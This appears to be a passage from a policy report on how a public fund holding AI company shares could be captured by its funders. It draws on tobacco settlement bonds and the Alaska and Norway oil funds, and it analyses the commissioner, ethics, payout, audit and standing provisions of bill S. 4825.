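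The cigarette taxes are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a state that raises its tax keeps the extra revenue. New York receives less than 13 percent of the national settlement payments, so when its rules reduce smoking, other states bear most of the lost settlement income. The bankruptcy of Philip Morris would have hurt all the states at once. This difference may explain why states passed ordinary rules but came to the company's aid in a crisis. A federal government with an AI fund would have no other states to share the loss with, so it would bear the full cost of each rule.

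In *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014) tested whether the settlement money directly affected policy. They scored every state and Washington, D.C., in four years between 1999 and 2006 on an index of 41 tobacco control measures. When a state received more settlement money per person, its score tended to be lower. The size of the estimate is hard to believe, because an extra $3 per resident, on an average of about $24, would lower a state's score by a full standard deviation. The effect came from the part of the index that covers money and staff, and the researchers found no significant change in the part that covers policies and programs.

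*Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013) found a different result for spending. States spent about 8 cents more on anti-smoking programs for each extra dollar of settlement money they received. The two studies measure different things, but together they don't show that the payments made states more lenient toward tobacco. It is much clearer that states used the money for other purposes. *What States Preparing for Opioid Lawsuit Funds Can Learn from Tobacco* (St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues, 2019) reports that less than 3 percent of it was going toward reducing tobacco use.

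### Selling the payments to investors

Haile proposed that states break the link between their income and cigarette sales by selling their future tobacco payments for a lump sum. In a typical sale, a state transfers its right to the payments to a shell company, which issues bonds and repays them with the payments. If people quit smoking faster than expected, the bondholders lose money. By 2013, governments had sold more than $47 billion of these bonds. An AI fund that sells its shares passes risk to the buyers in much the same way.

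The sales did move most of the risk to bondholders. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*, cigarette shipments fell from about 442 billion in 1999 to 166 billion in 2024, far below what many bond issuers had forecast. In June 2026 the shell company for Nassau County, New York, missed a $36 million payment, the first default on such bonds (Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026)). New York City still bears some of the risk because, to put off a default, its shell company now draws on revenue that would otherwise go to the city.

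But selling the payments doesn't seem to have made states tougher on tobacco. Jayawardhana and colleagues found no difference in tobacco control between states that had sold bonds and states that hadn't. Johnson and colleagues found that the sellers spent about $6 million a year less on anti-smoking programs, though the difference in spending per person was not statistically significant. Many of the largest sellers, including California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, used the proceeds mainly for budget relief.

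One likely reason is that the states still had a large income from cigarettes. In 2008 they collected $15.6 billion in tobacco taxes, almost twice the $8.2 billion they received from the settlement. A sale can also increase dependence temporarily, as in Virginia, where the treasurer needed Philip Morris to look solvent the week of the sale. A government preparing to sell AI shares would have a similar reason to hold back a damaging safety report until after the sale. Small sales on dates fixed by law would reduce that temptation, because less money would depend on each one.

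### Oil companies and Alaska's tax rate

Alaska's Permanent Fund gave oil companies very little to influence. They had no seats on its board, its investments were spread around the world, and the state constitution fixed the minimum share of royalties it received. The companies concentrated on the state's production tax, which goes to the state budget rather than the fund and which legislators could change by a simple majority.

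In 2006 Alaska's governor, Frank Murkowski, proposed a 20 percent tax on oil profits, and many legislators wanted a higher rate. VECO, an Alaskan company that built and maintained facilities for the oil producers, tried to keep the rate at 20 percent. The FBI secretly filmed its chief executive, Bill Allen, and a vice president, Rick Smith, dealing with legislators in a Juneau hotel suite. In May 2007 both men pleaded guilty to bribery and admitted giving public officials more than $400,000 in illegal benefits. Prosecutors never charged the major oil producers.

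Juries convicted two state representatives, Pete Kott and Vic Kohring, later that year. In 2008 another jury convicted US Senator Ted Stevens of concealing gifts, most of them from Allen. Courts threw out all three convictions because prosecutors had withheld evidence from the defense. The government dropped its case against Stevens, and Kott and Kohring pleaded guilty to lesser charges.

Legislators settled on a rate of 22.5 percent in August 2006, despite bribes meant to secure 20 percent. After the scandal, the new governor, Sarah Palin, persuaded them to raise it to 25 percent, with a surcharge that climbed as profits rose.

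The industry did much better by legal means. In 2013 Governor Sean Parnell, a former ConocoPhillips lobbyist, proposed dropping the surcharge, a change that would greatly reduce the tax when prices were high. Legislators then raised the base rate to 35 percent but added a credit for each barrel. Supporters argued that the surcharge discouraged investment while Alaska's oil production was declining. The state senate passed the bill by 11 votes to 9, and two of the 11 senators worked for ConocoPhillips. Both had asked to be excused, but the rules required them to vote unless every colleague agreed.

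Opponents of the cut collected enough signatures to force a referendum in August 2014. The campaign to keep the cut spent about $15 million, mostly from BP, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil, while the repeal side spent well under $1 million. Voters kept it by about 53 percent to 47.

The dividend probably had little effect on that vote, because repealing the cut would not have reduced anyone's check. Oil then supplied about 90 percent of the state's unrestricted revenue and many of its best-paid jobs, so Alaskans had other reasons to fear driving the companies away. Keeping funders from influencing a fund therefore shifts their lobbying to the tax that pays for it. An AI fund that held its funders' shares would add a second reason to tax them lightly, since a higher tax would lower the value of shares citizens already owned through the fund.

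### Norway's 78 percent tax

Norway depends on oil at least as visibly as Alaska, but it taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, through the ordinary 22 percent company tax and a special petroleum tax. The combined rate has stayed the same for about three decades, under governments of both left and right.

The design of the tax helps it survive. Companies deduct their costs at the same rate, so the state in effect pays 78 percent of the cost of a new field and takes 78 percent of the profit. A project that makes money before tax generally still does so afterward. Norway's budget also draws on a small percentage of the whole oil fund, so this year's hospital funding doesn't depend on a company drilling this year.

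Norway has still given way under pressure. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, the government proposed temporary tax relief for new projects. Oil companies and unions wanted more, and parliament granted a considerably larger deduction than proposed, although economists warned that it would make some unprofitable projects worth building for the companies.

Sanders and Schneier argue that dependence on oil companies has held back Norway's climate action. Norway still issues new drilling licenses, which fits their claim, but it has also taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore platforms since 1991. The shares that Norway's wealth fund holds in foreign oil companies can't explain much of this dependence, because most of the state's oil money comes from taxes, its direct stakes in fields and its holding in Equinor.

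A government that earns a great deal from an industry can still tax and regulate it. Norway's experience shows most clearly that a government can keep taxing an industry heavily if its spending doesn't depend on that year's payments. This lesson applies to an AI fund, although Norway also has the advantage that its oil can't move to another country.

### What a rule would cost each resident

Suppose a fund holds $7 trillion, entirely in AI shares, and pays out 5 percent a year to 340 million people, or about $1,030 each. A rule that lowers the value of AI companies by 10 percent cuts the fund by $700 billion and each person's annual payment by about $100, or roughly $400 for a family of four. If only a tenth of the fund is in AI shares, the same rule costs each person about $10 a year.

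The yearly loss per person is the payout per person multiplied by the share of the fund in AI and by the percentage fall in the value of those holdings. The table applies this formula to two sizes of fall, assuming the rest of the fund keeps its value.

| Share of the fund in AI companies | Fund's loss if AI shares fall 10% | Yearly loss per person, 10% fall | Yearly loss per person, 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
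| 100 percent | $700 billion | $103 | $515 |
| 40 percent | $280 billion | $41 | $206 |
| 10 percent | $70 billion | $10 | $51 |

The middle row is included because a broad American index is less diversified than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that eight large technology companies with significant AI activities, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, made up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Not all of their value comes from AI, so 40 percent is an upper estimate for those eight. To reduce that share to a tenth, the fund would probably need to add a lot of foreign shares, bonds or property.

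Basing the payout on the fund's five-year average would delay the loss to the public. A 10 percent fall in the fund would cut each person's payout by only about $20 in the first year, and the cut would reach the full $100 in the fifth. Voters are less likely to blame a rule for such a gradual cut. Officials would still see the $700 billion loss at once, and the companies would point it out to them.

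If the fund held only OpenAI's proposed gift of 5 percent of its shares, a 10 percent fall in their value would cost each person about 60 cents a year.

### The government as shareholder and regulator

In the summer of 2026 the same officials were discussing shares in AI companies and deciding when those companies could release their products. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Altman is also understood to have pitched the government stake to Lutnick, among other officials. Anthropic had just spent most of June with two of its models disabled worldwide under the first US export controls applied to an AI model.

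Officials and companies could easily end up discussing a release and shares in the same meeting, though none of this shows that anyone traded one for the other. A company that has just lost several weeks of sales has a strong reason to be generous, and an official who wants to announce a deal has a reason to be flexible.

Senator Sanders thinks government ownership would strengthen oversight. He argued in the *New York Times* that voting shares and board seats would give the government the power "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". Critics usually underrate this argument. A regulator mostly learns what a company chooses or is obliged to report, while a director can ask for internal test results and see a launch plan months before the public does. An owner can also act at once, whereas a new rule may take years and then be challenged in court. According to the Congressional Research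 Service, the Chinese government's investments in AI companies often come with decision-making rights. However, that government also has many other ways to control companies.

Sanders and Schneier argue that if a government owned shares in AI companies, the companies would influence it more than it would influence them. For example, they expect that a government that owned Nvidia shares would want more chip sales. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because the billionaires expect to gain more from favorable policies in return.

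Research on public ownership gives some support to the concern that a government's financial stake in companies can weaken their regulation. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The publicly owned ones were more likely to break clean air and drinking water rules, and regulators were less likely to punish them. The parallel with an AI fund is imperfect, because governments run those facilities directly and pay any fines out of public money.

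The Treasury's ownership of General Motors after the 2008 crisis is a closer parallel to a public stake in an AI company, but the evidence from it is less conclusive. In 2010, while the government was the largest shareholder, federal safety regulators reviewed reports of airbags failing in GM cars and decided against a formal investigation. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch linked to more than 100 deaths. But the regulators had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so ownership probably wasn't the reason.

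Sanders's argument for public ownership works best for access to information and for decisions inside a company, such as whether to delay a launch. It works badly for rules that would reduce the whole industry's profits, because they would also reduce the income of a government that owned half of every AI company. Congress could get much of the information without owning shares by requiring companies to report their test results to a regulator and admit inspectors.

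### Safeguards and their limits

Diversification does the most to reduce dependence, because the public loses less money when a rule hurts AI companies. It can even turn some losses into gains. If an antitrust case forced AI companies to charge less, a fund that held only their shares would lose money, but a fund that owned the whole market would gain, because it would also hold shares in the thousands of businesses that buy AI services. A $7 trillion fund would take decades to sell its AI shares, so diversification can't help it quickly. Diversification also doesn't reduce the government's dependence on taxes from AI companies, just as states that sold their tobacco settlement payments still depended on cigarette taxes.

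The agencies that regulate AI should get their money from somewhere other than the fund. If an agency's budget came from the yearly payout, a rule that lowered AI share prices would also cut the agency's staff. The US Food and Drug Administration avoids this problem when it charges tobacco companies for its work on tobacco. Congress fixed the total fees at $712 million a year, and the companies divide them by market share, so the agency loses nothing if people smoke less. Separate funding protects the agency's staff from a conflict of interest, but not the elected officials above them.

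State regulators can partly protect against that weakness if they have no share in the money. According to Tom's Hardware, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in July 2026. If Congress gave each state government a share of the fund, those officials would be in the position Gregoire was in when she asked for a lower bond. Payments to residents would have a similar but milder effect, since most attorneys general are elected.

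Nobody who regulates AI companies should sit on the fund's board. Alaska's revenue commissioner collects oil taxes and is also a trustee of the state's wealth fund, which does little harm because oil shares are a small part of that fund. A commerce secretary who controlled both model releases and a large block of OpenAI stock would have a serious conflict. The rule should also stop regulators from telling trustees about decisions in advance, or the fund could sell its shares before the public heard the news. The president would still have a conflict, because he or she would oversee the regulators and, in most designs, the board.

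Congress could bar regulators from considering how a decision would affect the fund's value. Courts can overturn a decision if the agency relied on something Congress told it to ignore, so a citizen or rival company harmed by a lenient ruling would have grounds to sue. Proving what an official had in mind would be difficult, and the rule would rarely help when an agency did nothing, because courts seldom order agencies to act. A deadline in the law, such as 90 days to decide on a model's safety tests, would give courts something to enforce.

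## Testing a draft law and checking the fund once it runs

A draft law can shut the companies out of one decision and leave another wide open, so anyone judging it should check each choice separately. Seven questions cover them:

1. Can a funder stop the money? Look for installments, rights to take shares back, and conditions like the market-share clause in the tobacco settlement.
2. Can a funder change the rules? Find out who can amend the founding document and whether the company has to agree.
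3. Can a funder pick the people? Read the clauses on nominations, dismissals and empty seats.
4. Can a funder gain from the investments? Look for bans on selling, long lock-ups, purchases of new shares and rescues.
5. Can a funder use the votes? The usual sign is a promise to follow management, as in the Intel deal.
6. Can a funder touch the payouts? Check who chooses the recipients, the date and the form of payment.
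7. Can a funder limit criticism? Look for secrecy agreements and for any right to approve research.

The answers should come from the text, whatever the sponsors intend. Any point the text leaves open should count as a yes, because someone will settle it later and the companies will want to influence how. The test doesn't measure dependence, which can be strong even if every answer is no.

### How S. 4825 chooses its commissioners

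Senator Sanders's bill would place the fund in the Treasury under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, but under the U.S. Senate text the president could choose only from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. The majority leader would supply names for the chair, a labor representative, a representative of public safety or national security, and someone with experience of AI. The Speaker would supply names for the vice chair, a privacy expert, and someone who has managed a pension fund or similar institution. For all except the chair and vice chair, the leaders would have to consult the senior members of both parties on a relevant committee.

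AI companies have no formal part in the appointments, but the lists are weaker protection than they look. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name and in effect make the appointment. It also sets no deadline for submitting one. The president has to nominate someone within 30 days of receiving a list, but a majority leader who never sent one could leave four of the seven seats empty, including that of the chair, who hires the staff. A company that wanted a weak commission would therefore need to persuade only that leader not to send a list. A president might also ignore the lists.

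No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, but the other three could be independents who agree with the president on everything. Their five-year terms would not be staggered, so most of the commission could turn over within a few months. Only one commissioner would need to have managed a large fund, which is a low requirement for a portfolio that Sanders values at $7 trillion.

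Commissioners would earn a daily rate, so the drafters evidently expected them to work part-time. The pay clause applies to commissioners who are not already federal officials, which implies that federal officials could serve. The draft would not bar a commerce secretary who decides on model releases from also voting the fund's shares.

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection probably would not survive the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which came eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill.

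### The ethics rules and whom they miss

The bill is strictest about the jobs commissioners take after leaving office. For five years, a former commissioner could not work for, take pay from or join the board of any AI company covered by the tax. Existing federal limits are much shorter. Anyone who had worked for such a company in the previous two years could not be appointed. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents would have to give up any financial interest in the companies, and commissioners would keep their other shares in a blind trust.

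These rules have several holes:

- The rule on past jobs covers employees. A consultant, outside lawyer or venture capitalist who had made a fortune from Anthropic could take the AI seat after selling the shares.
- A commissioner would have to stand aside only from decisions "uniquely affecting" a former employer, apparently only for the first two years. A decision that affected both OpenAI and Anthropic would not count.
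- The same clause refers to companies that "formerly employed" a commissioner's spouse. It doesn't clearly cover a spouse who still works there.
- The ban on financial interests has no exception for broad index funds. Read literally, it would make commissioners sell most ordinary retirement investments, while a blind trust might buy AI shares without their knowledge.

The largest gap is that these rules apply only to commissioners, not to the people who work for them. General federal law stops government employees from handling matters in which they have a financial stake, and it would cover the commission's staff. It might not cover the commission's representatives on company boards, because they may not be federal employees. Those representatives would see confidential plans and cast votes, and nothing in the bill would stop one from accepting a job at the company the following week. The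 bill also caps staff pay at a federal rate of roughly $185,000 a year, and AI companies can offer many times that.

Applying the rules to everyone who acts for the fund would close most of this gap. The ban on later employment would have to be shorter than five years for staff, or few good people would apply.

### The 5 percent payout and the bailout ban

The U.S. Senate summary says the fund "will distribute" 5 percent of its value, though the bill leaves that to Congress. The bill bases the 5 percent on the average of the fund's month-end values during the same fiscal year. Congress would therefore have to approve the spending before anyone knew the limit, and a crash would reduce what the public receives much faster than under Alaska's five-year average.

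Getting the cash is harder. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call read this as a ban on all sales, but the clause doesn't forbid voluntary ones. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so for it to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 pay in a year. If they paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

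A payout that relies on dividends also gives power to whoever sets them, normally the company's board. The commission could use its votes to change that board, but a fund with 5 percent of OpenAI could not, so the company would decide each year how much cash citizens received. A law should let the fund sell shares to meet its payout rule.

The bailout ban forbids using the fund's money to help an insolvent AI company or keep one from failing. The clause is good but covers only "amounts in the Fund". The Treasury could still lend its own money, Congress could vote for a rescue, and an agency could sign a generous contract. The commission could also use its votes to have one AI company buy another that is about to collapse, because the buyer's cash doesn't belong to the fund. The bill's ban on coordinating competitors might prevent some of these mergers.

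Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The clause does little to address this, because the incentive would affect the officials who control all public money outside the fund. Congress could at least forbid agencies to rescue a company without a recorded vote, and require an estimate of how much the fund's shares would gain from the rescue.

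### OpenAI's outline and individual accounts

OpenAI's April proposal is a few sentences long and leaves almost all of the questions unanswered. That is normal for an early idea, and it would be unfair to read bad intent into every gap. But OpenAI expects the companies to help settle who pays, so the funders would have some say over the missing terms.

Individual accounts come in several versions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called universal capital accounts "another vehicle" for sharing the gains from AI, alongside a tax-funded basic income, according to Roll Call. Anthropic's version has no legal text to test, so the table uses Trump Accounts, which already exist.

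| Can a funder... | S. 4825 | OpenAI's outline and 5 percent offer | Trump Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the money? | No. The tax is compulsory. | Yes. The offer is voluntary until the company hands over the shares. | Yes, for donations. The government's $1,000 deposit is set by law. |
| Change the rules? | Only by persuading Congress, which can amend the act like any other. | Open. OpenAI names no legal form. | Only by persuading Congress. Money already deposited belongs to the child. |
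| Pick the people? | Not formally, but two congressional leaders write every list. | Open. It describes no board. | There is no board that holds the donated money. |
| Gain from the investments? | Yes. Nothing makes the fund sell, and the bailout ban covers only its own money. | Yes. The fund may buy AI companies, with no limit on funders. | Slightly. The index funds hold the companies at market weight. |
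| Use the votes? | No. The commission casts them. | Open. | No. The index fund managers cast them. |
| Touch the payouts? | No. Congress decides each year. | Open. Returns "could" go to citizens. | Yes. Donors can choose children by birth year or region. |
| Limit criticism? | Partly. No clause voids secrecy agreements. | Open. | Hardly. No fund staff report on the donors. |

S. 4825 protects the fund from companies far better than the other two. Its main weakness is that companies can lobby the politicians who write the lists and vote on the payout. Trump Accounts give donors power over who benefits, but very little over anything else. OpenAI's plan could still pass on every question if Congress wrote the terms without the company.

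### What the existing scorecards measure

Someone defending a new AI fund would probably cite the existing governance standards for sovereign wealth funds. The best known are the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that a group of funds agreed in 2008 on their legal basis, institutions and investments. Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds assess themselves against the principles every three years. Nobody audits or scores the answers, according to Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025), a ranking by a research and consulting firm. Norway's fund manager left the forum in 2016, and the forum's members now manage about half of all sovereign wealth money, down from three-quarters in 2008.

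The Santiago Principles are a useful checklist for basic administration, but they cover funders much less, because oil money usually reaches a fund through the state. One principle is that a fund should disclose where its money comes from. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) lists the state's share of mineral royalties as the source. An AI fund could meet the same standard by naming OpenAI, even if OpenAI chose half the board.

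Another principle is that funds should not use inside information or improper government influence to compete with private investors. Alaska's corporation answered that it doesn't belong to the federal government and so has no access to federal secrets. An American AI fund could not give that answer, because the federal government would own the fund while also testing and licensing the companies' products.

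Self-assessments also describe rules but not whether people follow them. Alaska's answer on ethics lists the state's ethics law and the board's own standards, but doesn't mention that a trustee had resigned the year before during an investigation into her contacts with staff.

Global SWF's scoreboard is harder for funds to inflate because outsiders do the scoring. It rates 200 state-owned investors on 25 yes-or-no questions, using only public information. Ten concern governance, ten sustainability and five resilience, and each is worth 4 percentage points. Norway's fund scored 100 percent in the 2026 edition, up from 92 percent the year before, while the average was 60 percent (Global SWF (2026)). Alaska's fund scored 56 percent in the 2025 edition. Global SWF gives its full 2026 report only to subscribers.

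None of the questions behind these scores is about whether the people who pay into a fund can influence it, so the gap between the two funds does not mean that Alaska's is nearly twice as easy to capture. Global SWF says American funds as a group fall short mainly on sustainability, which includes questions about climate targets and annual environmental reports. The governance questions nearly all concern disclosure, such as whether a fund publishes its accounts, strategy and yearly return. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, whose chairman is the crown prince, scored 100 percent in 2025.

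In 2026 the firm revised one question to cover whether a fund uses AI or invests in it. A fund made of donated OpenAI stock would presumably earn that point immediately, even though the stock is its closest tie to its funder.

Global SWF, which rates the funds, also has customers among them. Of the 200 funds in the 2025 edition of its ratings, 45 had subscribed to its data service or sent staff to its training courses. Global SWF discloses this and says no fund pays for its rating.

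The independence score that Clark and colleagues built from the Santiago Principles has a similar weakness, because a trust separate from government but controlled by a company could rate very highly on it.

### Holdings, contracts, meetings and audits

An AI fund therefore needs checks that these scorecards leave out, starting with a full list of what it owns. Norway's fund publishes every holding and its value, except in real estate, according to Global SWF. An AI fund should also publish each purchase and sale of a funder's shares, with the date and price, soon after the trade.

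The fund should publish its contracts with funders and a register of every contact between a funder and the fund's trustees or investment staff. Each entry needs the date, the names of those involved and the subject. The register would miss private conversations, but anyone who left a meeting out would be breaking a clear rule.

Alaska has two useful rules on disclosure. A trustee or employee who acquires an interest in something the fund has invested in must tell the board immediately, and the disclosure goes into the public minutes. The chief investment officer may waive the normal process for hiring an outside manager, but must report the waiver and the reasons at a regular board meeting. An AI fund should also report any exception that benefits a funder, with the reasons, at a regular board meeting.

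Alaska law also requires an outside audit every year. The board's audit committee hires the firm after an open competition, and the firm's lead partner has to change every five years. At a May 2026 meeting, recorded in Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG said it gives private investments extra attention and uses specialist teams to check their valuations. The same emphasis is right for an AI fund, because unlisted shares are the easiest to misvalue.

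KPMG also does not tell the corporation its materiality threshold, the smallest error it considers large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. Keeping the number secret makes it harder for managers to hide things just below it. But for an investment fund, auditors often set the threshold at around 1 percent of assets. On a $42.6 billion holding of OpenAI shares, that is $426 million, so the fund could do the company a $50 million favor and still get a clean audit. The fund would need a second, narrower audit of every transaction with a funder, whatever its size.

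The auditor should be independent of the funders as well as the fund. That is difficult because the largest accounting firms all want work from technology companies. Deloitte audits Microsoft, EY audits Alphabet and PwC audits Nvidia. Banning every firm with ties to a funder would leave few big enough for the job, so the law should at least require the auditor to publish its fees from each funder.

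Norway also has a permanent Supervisory Council, which oversees the central bank, including the division that runs the oil fund. Parliament elects its 15 members. The council chooses the bank's auditor, has its own staff and reports to parliament. It publicly objected to Nicolai Tangen's first plan for his hedge fund stake. It checks whether the bank follows the rules, not whether its investments are wise, so the managers can invest without asking politicians.

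Alaska's equivalent is weaker. A legislative committee oversees the fund and may order a yearly audit of its investments but doesn't have to. The legislature also approves the corporation's budget, so the politicians who oversee the fund can also use that budget to pressure it.

S. 4825 has no audit clause. The Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, can examine most agencies without special permission, so the omission matters less for an agency than for a private trust, which the office generally couldn't examine unless a law allowed it. In either case, Congress should require a yearly audit and have the auditors publish it without needing the fund's approval.

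### Who could take the fund to court

An audit can reveal that a fund's trustees did a company a favor, but someone may have to sue to undo it. If the trustees delayed a sale of OpenAI shares because the company asked them to, the fund's legal form would determine who could challenge the delay.

| Form | Who could probably sue | Who probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| State constitutional fund | In Alaska, almost any citizen, if the act breaks the constitution or a statute | In states with stricter rules, anyone without a personal loss |
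| Federal account or commission | Very few people | Taxpayers, citizens awaiting a payout, individual members of Congress |
| Public corporation | The corporation itself, and citizens where state law is generous | For a federal corporation, the same people as above |
| Private charitable trust | A trustee, the state attorney general, and the company that created it unless it gave up the right | Ordinary citizens |
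| Individual account | The owner or a parent, against a firm that mishandled the account | Anyone who objects to a donor's choice of children |

The federal row is the most worrying because it covers S. 4825 and most other plans. Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete harm that the court can remedy. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retirees accused their pension plan of losing about $750 million through bad investments. The Supreme Court threw the case out 5–4 because their monthly payments were fixed and had not changed. Citizens whose payments rose and fell with the fund's value would have a better argument, but they would lose it under S. 4825 because Congress could appropriate less than 5 percent, or nothing, however well the commission invested.

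Companies, by contrast, can sue over a tax they have to pay, and shareholders who lost half their stake could at least try. A federal commission would therefore end up in court if it treated the companies harshly but not if it treated them gently, which would give a commissioner who disliked litigation one more reason to be gentle.

A private trust has the same imbalance if its deed leaves the company's right to sue in place. The public would have to rely on a state attorney general to sue on its behalf, and the attorney general may be busy or may want the company's new data center in the state.

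Congress could improve matters by entitling each resident to a fixed percentage of the fund's value, with no yearly vote. Every resident would then lose money from a bad decision and might be able to sue over it. But this stake would also make the public more dependent on AI companies.

A law could also let private people sue in the government's name and keep part of what they recover. Congress has long allowed this for fraud against the government, and the Supreme Court accepted such suits in 2000, though some judges have since questioned them. The reward would attract lawyers without any payment to the public. These suits would work best for breaches that a court can put a dollar value on, such as a sale to a funder below market price, and badly for a delay that might have been an honest mistake.

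### Early signs of capture

Most capture would never reach a court, because each decision would look reasonable by itself. A pattern across many decisions is easier to see, and outsiders could count several of these:

- Purchases: the share of the fund's spending that goes to each funder, compared with the funder's weight in the index. If a company makes up 1 percent of the index and gets 5 percent of the purchases, the fund should explain why.
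- Late sales: how many scheduled sales of funders' shares the fund has missed, and by how many days.
- Valuations: the difference between the official value of unlisted shares and the price when the fund or anyone else sells some.
- Votes: how often the fund supports management at its funders, compared with other companies of similar size.
- Meetings: how many each funder gets, and how many of those happen in the month before a sale or vote.
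- Staff: how many people leave for a funder, and how many arrive from one.
- Empty seats: how long each place on the board stays vacant, and who has failed to fill it.

The number of staff who leave for AI companies should be compared with the rate at similar investment funds, because AI companies hire a lot of people and some staff would join them even if nobody had done anyone a favor. Suppose one in ten people who leave similar funds goes to an AI company, and ten people leave this one in a year. Three or more of them would go to AI companies by chance about one year in 14, so that would be no reason for alarm. Five or more would do so by chance less than once in 500 years. The fund would have to publish where former staff work for at least two years after they leave, and name the senior staff.

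An outside body should compile the figures. For a federal fund, this could be the Government Accountability Office, which would publish them every year and set the limits in advance. If a figure went over its limit, the board would have to respond in writing within 60 days, and the narrower audit would cover the decisions behind it. Managers would learn to stay just under the limits, so the auditors should change some of the measures every few years.
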